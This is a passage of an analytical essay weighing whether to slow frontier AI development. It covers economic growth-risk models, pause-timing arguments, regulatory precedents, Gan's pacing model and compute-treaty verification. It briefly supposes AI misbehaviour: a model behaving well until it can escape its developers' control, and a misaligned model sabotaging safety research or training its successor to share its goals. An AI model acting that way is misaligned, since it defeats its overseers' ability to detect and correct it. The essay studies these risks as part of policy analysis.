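A planner who responds to the danger can change this. In the numerical example, once the planner has started making sacrifices, going faster makes things worse only if the hazard rate rises with more than the fifth power of speed. The authors warn against reading much into that result, because it relies on safety measures that cover every experiment at once, such as testing sewage for viruses, rather than safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

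In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner restated their claim in terms of the growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is typically positive and "may easily be high". Raising growth up to that rate also makes people safer, but raising it further increases the risk.

| Version | Where the danger comes from | What faster growth does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Producing consumer goods | Raises risk at first, lowers it in the long run |
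| 2024 | The level of technology or, in a separate model, new discoveries | Usually lowers risk or leaves it unchanged, unless policy fails badly or speed is itself dangerous |
| December 2025 | Existing technology and new discoveries | Lowers risk up to some rate, and may raise it beyond that |

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the passage about a finite safest rate of growth but still concludes that slowing down is a mistake because risk "is outrun". This conclusion doesn't follow, because although the passage puts the safest rate above zero, AI could already be improving faster than that rate.

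More importantly for AI, the result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well be safer than changing the pace of all research. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Slowing frontier AI while safety research and the rest of the economy continue is a selective policy of this kind, so their general case against deceleration doesn't settle whether it would work.

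The timing is also a problem, because a hazard rate that falls by 0.4 percent a year takes about 170 years to halve. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's announcement, a reader who mostly defended the model conceded that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of faster growth never materialise. AI could make incomes grow much faster than 2 percent a year, but people would then have to become more careful just as quickly.

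### One planner for the whole world

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on existential risk, thinks the model assumes away nearly the whole problem because it has a single planner who chooses for all of humanity. Such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons, because it would have had no enemy to use them against. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it would have paid for enough surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop Covid-19. It would also have no rival to beat, so nobody would take risks with AI for that reason.

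Real governments get only part of the benefit when they make the world safer. Even the largest country has a small fraction of the world's people, politicians think about their term in office, and each voter is a tiny share of those affected. Shulman's more damaging point is that a country that fears conquest will spend on dangerous weapons however rich it is, because losing to a rival can look as bad as a global disaster. By contrast, he thinks a world government with sensible regulators would delay AI to allow for safety work even if the chance of it destroying society were only 1 percent.

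One commenter in the same forum discussion accepted that the lack of coordination matters but thought short-sightedness matters more. The United States might spend ten times as much on reducing existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as Americans, and it would spend many times more than that if it cared about future generations as much as the present one. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future also raises the stakes of a conflict. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared long-run totalitarianism.

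Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already allows for a short-sighted planner, which this reply takes to be the larger problem, but it still has no second country. The 2024 paper addresses this gap with a caveat that the benefit of faster growth may shrink or reverse if policy is not optimal. It cites work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner think a slowdown lowers total risk only if the failure of policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman's examples give reason to think the failure is that severe and lasting.

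In their own counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how technology grows, so that $x = (1+t)^{-2}$ and the hazard rate is $Ax$. If technology grows with the square root of $1+t$, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Real legislatures probably behave more like this example than like the optimal planner.

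*The Economics of p(doom)* uses a similar assumption for AI. If nothing reduces the danger, faster growth raises the extinction hazard, even when the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption. So whether growth economics favours speed depends largely on how quickly governments regulate as the danger grows.

### Forecasts that already count on regulation

People who expect governments to respond will give lower estimates of the risk, and others may then use those estimates to argue that no response is needed.

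Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if nobody acts, and that government action would cut it by 80 percent, to 4 percent. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance of a timely warning and a 60 percent chance that governments act on it. Governments then act in 30 percent of cases, and the forecast risk is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.2 percent.

Someone who trusts governments more would get a much lower number from the same view of the technology:

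| View of governments | Timely warning | They act on it | Risk removed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do nothing | – | – | – | 20 percent |
| They respond sometimes | 50 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent | 15.2 percent |
| They respond reliably | 90 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 4.6 percent |

The risk is as low as 4.6 percent only because politicians are expected to regulate AI. If they take that number as a reason not to regulate, the risk goes back up to 20 percent.

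It may even be impossible to publish an accurate forecast. Suppose governments act only if the published risk is above 10 percent, and action still removes 80 percent of the risk. If the true risk is 20 percent without action, any forecast above 10 percent lowers it to 4 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 20, so no single number is accurate. The forecaster can instead publish two numbers, 20 percent without new regulation and 4 percent with it. A government needs to know the 16-point difference between them.

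Surveys of AI researchers generally ask for one overall probability, so it is hard to tell how much a low answer reflects confidence in the technology and how much it reflects confidence in governments. Asking the same people for the probability with and without regulation would take little extra effort and would show how far expected regulation explains the low estimates.

The example also shows roughly how much preparation could help. Raising the chance that governments act on a warning from 60 to 90 percent would cut the forecast by 2.4 points. Winter and Bullock hope for this kind of gain when they ask governments to build capacity early. Acting without waiting for a warning would cut the forecast by 11.2 points, but governments would then bear the burden of regulation even if the danger turned out not to be real.

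### Do disasters bring rules?

Thalidomide is the standard example of a disaster that led to regulation. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957. Women who took it while pregnant gave birth to more than 10,000 children with malformed limbs and other injuries, and the company withdrew it in late 1961. In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law that required companies to prove a drug works before selling it.

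The thalidomide disaster seems to have saved an existing bill more than it shaped its contents. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported in July 1962 how narrowly the United States had escaped the disaster. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had prevented it by refusing to approve thalidomide. She could do so under a 1938 law that Congress had passed after another medicine killed about 100 people. The new law's best-known requirement was proof that drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was that it wasn't safe.

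The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is closer to what people hope for with AI, because it was frightening and did little harm. Part of a reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and demanded better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The commission could move quickly because it already existed, employed engineers and had the power to stop a reactor.

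Less than a week after Three Mile Island, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The secret weapons programme carried on through the 1980s. An accident can't create public pressure if the people responsible hide it, and an AI company or a military could also hide a failure in its own systems.

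Publicity isn't enough to bring about regulation either. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and nearly everyone in the United States must have heard about it. Four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents had enough power to stop the bill, and Callander worries that the AI industry could become powerful enough to block regulation too.

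Four cases are too few to establish how often danger leads to regulation, especially since people are more likely to remember disasters that changed the law. But the cases do show that the regulatory response can fail in more than one way. A forecaster who assumes a 90 percent chance of an effective response would need much stronger evidence than these cases provide.

### Why AI might give less warning

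Society survived all these accidents and could write new rules afterward. Engineers and doctors also learned something from them about the larger danger. A partial meltdown involves many of the same faults as a full one, so fixing those faults makes a full meltdown less likely. AI may be different, because a model too weak to escape its developers' control has little reason to try, and a stronger one might behave well until it could succeed. If so, the small accidents would be of a different kind from the large one, and fixing their causes might not do much to prevent it.

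Governments may also have less time to respond to AI than they had with drugs. Congress passed its drug law five years after thalidomide first went on sale. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task would take 18 months. At that pace, a law that took five years would arrive long after the AI that prompted it had been replaced.

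The forecast's 50 percent chance of a warning has to apply to worlds heading for catastrophe, where warnings may be least likely. If the chance in those worlds is only 20 percent, the forecast rises from 15.2 to about 18 percent, even if harmless accidents are common everywhere else.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for a few weeks, though nothing close to a catastrophe had happened. Tests of new models also provide warnings before anyone has died. But a bad test result is easier to dispute than a reactor meltdown, and the company that would lose most from the result is often the one that best understands it.

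### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A government could instead decide in advance how it will respond to bad news. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study such a rule, which they call an adaptive speed limit.

In their model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Scaling it up teaches people about it but can't be undone, even if the news is bad. Waiting can also teach them something, but it delays the benefits. (Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes only learning by waiting.) The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it gets an outsized share of the gains or avoids some of the harm.

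The regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The firm can scale as it likes up to the cap without paying anything, but it can't go beyond it. The regulator can raise the cap as evidence comes in but can't lower it, since nobody can undo what the firm has already built. For example, if the cap is 100 units this year, the regulator might raise it to 150 next year if tests go well, or leave it at 100 if they go badly. The right cap in each period is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the firm itself and had only the evidence available to it.

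Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model, including a tax, has a better worst case than a cap. The worst case is taken over every way the firm might learn and every degree to which it might like risk more than society does. They first show that if the firm knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than steer the technology itself, and the cap achieves the same result. They then show that a firm with more information never makes the outcome worse, because it can depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower than the cap. If a firm that likes risk more than society does wants to slow down, society should want it to as well.

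Their second result is about whether the regulator would stick to the policy. Paying the firm to scale up to the cap could preserve the worst-case guarantee, but a firm with private bad news might then continue for the money, so the regulator would later want to cancel the payments. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. This matters for AI because a government's promise to be strict later has little effect if everyone expects it to give in.

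The same results hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. A regulator who adjusted the cap as evidence arrived would presumably also want to track how productive that safety work was, which is the unknown in Gan's model.

A cap also changes what happens when a government does nothing. When Congress failed to pass a gun bill after Sandy Hook, the old rules stayed in place and gun sales continued. Under a cap, frontier AI could not advance past the limit until a deadlocked government agreed to raise it. Companies would then have equally strong reasons to produce evidence that their models are safe and to lobby for a higher limit.

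The guarantee may still be poor, because it is only as good as what the regulator could achieve alone with the evidence it has. If a dangerous AI gives no sign of trouble until it is too late, the cap will rise on schedule. The regulator also has to be able to see how far the firm has scaled up and stop it at the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm. Their model has one firm and one regulator, so Shulman's objection applies to it too. A country that enforced the cap on its own companies would still have to worry about other countries' companies.

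## Would a slowdown lower the risk or raise it?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to remove more danger than builds up while they wait. Suppose the next advance carries a hazard of 0.10, and running current models adds 0.002 a month. A year's pause then adds 0.024, so it lowers total risk only if the year's safety research cuts the hazard of the advance by more than 24 percent. The required cut falls to about 21 percent if the same research also makes current models safer, because running them then adds less risk each month.

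A pause is easier to justify while current models are fairly weak and most of the danger lies ahead. If the remaining advances carried a hazard of only 0.02, a year's pause that added 0.024 would increase the total hazard even if researchers used the year to eliminate the entire 0.02.

Whether a real pause would pass this test depends on how productive safety research is. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his November 2026 model around that unknown.

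### Gan's model of pacing

The model starts with fully automated software engineering and ends, 18 months later at full speed, with AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. A lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab normally spends half of it on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers. Stronger models speed up capability research, while safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, that makes every later model safer. The hazard rate is

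$$\lambda = (h + k\dot{F})\,e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is capability and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it grows. The state hazard of the current model is $h$, and the step hazard of each unit of progress is $k$. Both rise steeply with capability, so at full speed three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Putting all compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

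A regulator makes two promises before learning how productive safety research is. The first is to keep the hazard rate at or below about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. The second is to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Without any, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's starting productivity, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay, so no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the starting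 figure.

He finds a policy that works once productivity reaches 69 percent of that figure. The lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can do that path's capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half and keep the rest on safety. Whether any other policy would succeed between 57 and 69 percent is an open question.

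At the lowest workable productivity, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. That loss looks small mainly because services grow so fast that most of their five-year value comes near the end. Customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years. Compute also keeps doubling throughout, and it is hard to see who would pay for the chips while the companies had no customers.

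A regulator who knew that research was at least as productive as the starting figure could choose a milder version. The lab would spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then divide its compute among all three uses. This reduces five-year services by 4.1 percent and two-year services by about half, and can also leave a risk of 8 percent.

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of permitted delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The productivity of safety research comes from another of the project's guesses, that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regulation as a year's pause and works backward to calculate that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A pause therefore helps in his scenario because he assumed at the start that it would. The model is still useful for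 showing which promises are compatible, and that part doesn't depend on the 75 percent. The 57 and 69 percent thresholds stay the same if the risk at full speed is much lower and the ceiling is lowered to match.

They do depend on early lessons applying to later models. If half of what researchers learn about the first models doesn't apply to the strongest ones, learning first works only if research productivity is about 7 percent above the starting figure.

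### What each rule does to risk and delay

Gan also compares simpler rules, most of them from the AI Futures Project's four options. He sets each one to delay progress by at most a year, except the minimum share for safety alone, which takes compute from customers without delaying progress. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75 percent risk.

| Rule | Fall in risk, main scenario | Fall in risk if safety research is a quarter as productive |
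|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Minimum share for safety research only | 29.1 | 7.4 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 10.5 | Risk rises by 24.5 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | Risk rises by 12.1 |

The two pauses are equally long, but the one that gives compute to safety researchers lowers the risk more than four times as much. However, the AI Futures Project recommends starting with the other pause, because auditors can enforce it without having to tell safety research from capability research.

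The monthly cap does badly because the company carries on as usual until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to stay there. A moderate hazard adds up over many months, and the total risk reaches nearly 65 percent. A company that spent the first year on safety would meet the same cap with a total risk of 2 percent. Thirty months spent exactly at the cap would carry a 77 percent risk, so a monthly cap does little to limit the risk over the whole period. A regulator who cares about the total risk would do better to cap it directly.

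If safety research is less productive than the regulator expected, a pause, fixed shares or older research models would keep the same dates but leave the risk higher than planned. With a fixed cap, the delay grows instead. Gan's cap delays progress by 12 months in the main scenario, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival could hardly promise to keep such a cap.

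If safety research achieves nothing, the rule on fixed shares raises the risk by 5.4 points and the rule on older research models raises it by 16.8, because both make companies spend longer at dangerous levels of capability.

The AI Futures Project likes the rule partly because it slows progress most at high levels of capability, when the project thinks extra time is most valuable because more capable AI can help with safety research. The poor result for older research models conflicts with this reasoning. In the main scenario, current models are also most dangerous during those months. If safety research becomes more effective as compute grows, the rule cuts the risk by 36 points instead of 7. The project also likes that a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

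A cap on risk also rewards companies for reducing risk in ways other than slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to sabotage its research, for example, withdrawing the model is more useful than slowing down. Companies can also choose safer designs that need more compute. But companies will press the assessors for low risk estimates. The proposed limit of 1 percent a month is also extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

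Unlike all of these, a tax on deployment would charge companies when customers use powerful models. It could slow job losses by making AI more expensive to use. But it would do little about the danger from a company's own research, and might increase that danger. If customers bought less, a company could use the spare chips to train stronger models, at least until the lost revenue left it unable to buy more chips.

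### When a pause is worth most

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, compared with the roughly 40 years people now have left.

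People can also wait for a safer launch. In a simplified version of his model, waiting pays as long as

$$rP > m(1 - P)$$

where $P$ is the risk of launching now, $r$ is the yearly rate at which safety research lowers that risk, and $m$ is the yearly death rate while people wait. The left side is the risk that another year would remove. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) reached much the same condition for humanity as a whole, with the yearly risk of other catastrophes in place of the death rate.

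If people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom's $m$ is 2.5 percent. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If $r$ is 0.1, people gain nothing by waiting. If $r$ is 0.5, the best delay is about three years, and if $r$ is 2, it is less than a year and a half, because research soon removes most of the risk. In Bostrom's fuller calculations, the best delay is likewise usually under ten years, and longer delays make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

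The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks the paper's rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high, as he explains in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to nearly the same. The higher rate spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. With $r$ at 0.1, lowering the death rate from 2.5 to 0.75 percent raises the best delay from nothing to about ten years.

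Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations. For them, the drawback of waiting is the risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. He puts that risk at 0.1 percent a year. Depending on whose interests count, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He also warns against refusing to restart AI development until someone proves it safe, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

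In his paper, Bostrom advises moving quickly until people can build AI with general human-level abilities, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent, but that description leaves out the pause. Bostrom also notes that he didn't address which timing would minimise existential risk, so we can't conclude from the paper what would be best overall.

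In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk most if it starts at the very beginning. It then cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, provided the lab moves its capability compute to safety and later resumes at the old pace. Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. The best start is then in the tenth month, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning. Choosing the best month therefore lowers the risk much less than pausing at all. But in the main scenario, a pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk.

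The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about when an AI system becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, catastrophe can happen only once the system is launched, so researchers can safely study a finished system before then. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous as soon as it exists. If a company could reliably contain a new system before launch, the case for Bostrom's late pause would be much stronger.

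### Work could move to less careful developers

A company that slows down may let a less careful one build the next system first. Suppose the leader's next system carries a 10 percent risk, a pause would cut that to 5 percent, and a rival's system would carry a 20 percent risk. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of building its system first.

Badly written rules make it more likely that a slowdown will leave AI development to less cautious people. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes regulation with so many loopholes that it works as an honour system. People who worry about the risks might then leave AI development altogether, while those who worry less carry on. Carlsmith worries that if democracies slow down and authoritarian states don't, those states might use AI to gain lasting military and economic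 dominance. He thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

The AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use methods that Americans discovered. If China were still about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so if they raced ahead, China might steal the strongest models soon after the United States had them. A country that slowed down while improving its security could even end up with a larger lead.

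This reply works better for short pauses than for long ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years. Progress would probably be slower if the best-funded companies had stopped looking for better methods, though AI that automates research could speed it up.

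Carlsmith is more optimistic about rivalry inside one country, because a law can slow every company there at once. A company that slows down on its own can safely do so only until its rivals catch up.

### Unused compute could come back all at once

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they can use all of them when it ends. People call this build-up an overhang. With compute doubling every six months, a lab that paused for a year would restart with four times as much compute. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start therefore delays the end of the period by only about five months.

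That pause lowers the risk by nearly 5 points even if safety researchers learn nothing. Waiting with a weak model adds 0.028 of hazard, but the faster progress afterward removes 0.201, because the lab spends less time with dangerous models. This result assumes that each advance carries the same step hazard however fast the lab makes it. That seems doubtful, since a hurried lab has less time to test each model before building the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about the case where the hazard of progress rises more than in proportion to its speed. In that case, catching up could add more hazard than it removes.

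*We're Not Ready* describes a particularly bad kind of slowdown, in which a temporary ban on large training runs leaves companies free to buy hardware, find better algorithms and improve models they have already trained. Once the ban ended, progress might be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had never been a ban.

A government could prevent most of this by releasing the compute gradually. Under Gan's own policy, for example, the lab restarts with a smaller share of its chips on capability research and advances at the old pace. An international agreement is harder to unwind safely, because it may last longer and then collapse without warning. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop a country that breaks the agreement from using its stockpile to race ahead.

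How a pause ends also matters. One of Wiblin's interview guests prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect development to resume automatically after a pause, whereas society has to decide to end a moratorium. A moratorium would reduce the pressure to restart on a fixed date, but the compute would still be available when people decided to end it.

### Control over compute could concentrate power

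Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could put the most powerful AI in very few hands. He worries much less about ordinary domestic regulation. The US aviation regulator can ground a plane without building planes itself, and an AI regulator could likewise stop a company without owning a model.

There is no neutral regulator to do this between countries. A government that wanted approval for its next model would have to show its methods to international inspectors, some of whom might secretly work for a rival. It might refuse. Instead, all the countries might agree to share their secrets and merge their work into a single project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever ran that project or enforced those rules could have enormous power.

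In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that strict control of chips is also dangerous because whoever ran the system could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, which might be worse than extinction. Chips are harder to control without invading people's privacy than uranium, which supporters of control often cite as a precedent. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can control it without watching everyone who uses electricity, whereas AI chips have countless legitimate uses. Having advised the US government on chip exports, thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to block only the very risky uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

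This is a stronger objection to a long worldwide ban than to a short domestic slowdown. Auditors would enforce a minimum share of compute for customers by checking, at a few large companies, that the chips were serving customers and that nobody was using the results for training, without having to judge what each customer was doing. Over decades, however, algorithmic progress could force inspectors to search much smaller data centres and perhaps watch researchers too. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to police algorithms much scarier than controls on compute.

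He also points out that racing ahead can concentrate power in the company or government that wins. Extra time could help countries prepare for that, and they could limit the regulators' power by dividing oversight among several independent bodies or giving the rules an expiry date. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could more easily punish a company it disliked through a cap on risk, which depends on the judgment of assessors, than through minimum shares of compute, which apply to every company equally.

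### A badly timed pause could use up political support

If governments pause AI and nothing bad happens, many people may decide that the danger was never real. *We're Not Ready* warns that a belief that advocates had "cried wolf" could speed up the race after a pause. Carlsmith also worries about backlash and political polarisation if restraint requires large sacrifices without improving safety.

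Suppose politicians will accept only one pause, and that pausing now would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, while pausing at a more dangerous moment would cut it by 10. Waiting is better if the later pause has more than a 20 percent chance of happening. That chance could be low, because a new government might have other priorities, or officials might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the agreed level when it had already passed it.

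The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. An early start would give regulators practice and set a precedent, but it might use up part of the lead that a later pause would need. They all support immediate trials of moderate pacing.

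One such trial would make companies spend 5 percent of their compute on published safety research. That share is small enough that the project wouldn't mind if companies effectively used all of it to improve capabilities. If the trial produced useful safety work without much capability progress, regulators could raise the share to 25 percent. The trial would use up much less political support than a pause and might provide some evidence of how productive safety research is, though results on today's models may be a poor guide to how well it will work on much stronger ones.

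## Can a government stop AI development by decree?

A government can stop AI companies on its own territory. The US government had the power to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and a company can't quickly move a large data centre abroad. But a government can't stop development in other countries by decree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

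A lasting stop therefore has to cover the whole world, and each government needs a way to check that the others are complying. A long slowdown needs much the same checks as a ban.

### The regime that advocates propose

Scher and his co-authors work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper includes the full text of a draft treaty meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

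The treaty sets two thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. No training run could use more than $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models from 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they couldn't legally train most of them again.

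Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the thresholds. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations and about 200 years to perform $10^{26}$. Owners of 16 or fewer H100s could therefore keep them unmonitored, but couldn't use them to train anything close to a frontier model.

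Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors in the data centres would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. At first they would rely on physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant mechanisms built into later chips could do some of this checking.

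The treaty would also ban some research, because otherwise developers could keep making models more capable without using more compute. The ban would cover work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. An executive council led by the United States and China would run the system, and each country could also check compliance itself.

The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than the use of a trained model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The treaty can allow people to use today's models on the assumption that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster big enough to run it.

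### Which parts exist

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they accept that the political will doesn't exist. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, describes in his own paper how far along each part is.

| Part of the regime | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres | A count of the rest, including chips at military sites |
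| Tracking new chips | A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips | Chips that must report their location in order to work |
| Telling training from use | Prototypes and demonstrations | Devices that can withstand attack by a government |
| Limiting research | Few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them | An agreed definition of forbidden research, and access to secret state programmes |
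| Mutual inspection | A precedent in US-Soviet nuclear treaties | An agreement between the United States and China |

If governments don't trust the monitoring devices, they can switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This needs no new technology, but it would make the ban far more expensive because nobody could use the chips for anything.

Milder rules are closer to practical. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips so that auditors can check how much compute goes to capability research. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but by their own estimate, extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. This estimate applies to companies whose data centres the auditors can enter. Finding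 chips in a hostile country would be much harder.

### Koonin's objection

Koonin argues that AI has no physical signature for inspectors to look for. A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, as well as enrichment plants or reactors, which other countries can detect with satellites, seismic monitoring and air samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore visit sites and count material, though Iraq, North Korea and Libya each evaded it for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

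He thinks AI is harder to detect than either. From outside, a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather. People can copy a finished model in seconds, and the methods are in published papers. He writes that a determined developer needs no secret industrial complex because "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

He is right that satellites can't show what a chip is computing, so no country can verify a ban from a distance. But the draft treaty would put inspectors inside the data centres, much as nuclear inspectors go inside enrichment plants. His objection shows that verification needs the consent of the country under inspection, which may be hard to get, but it doesn't show that verification is impossible.

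Koonin also underestimates how much hardware the work takes. In his example, someone uses rented chips to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or small chunk of text. With 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, six times the treaty's upper limit. To finish in three months, the customer would need about 800 H100s, or many more for a frontier model, and the cloud company would know who was renting them.

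A country can't easily make its own chips either. Barnett notes that only a few factories produce advanced AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. The factories could therefore serve as a checkpoint, as DNA suppliers do for biology.

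Monitoring most chips may not be enough to enforce a ban. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, a government that controlled the other 100,000 would still have enough for a large frontier training run. Barnett warns that although most chips are in American data centres, the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts.

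Koonin's argument is stronger for finished models, because controlling chip factories cannot help once copies of a dangerous model are circulating. Barnett agrees, and concludes that governments should act before anyone trains one. Koonin concludes instead that governments should prepare to live with dangerous models by strengthening defences against AI-enabled attacks and seeking narrow agreements, for instance on AI that designs biological weapons. He would also require American developers to document their models' capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body. Barnett wants mandatory reporting too, so governments could start there without first deciding who is right about a ban.

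### How better methods erode a threshold

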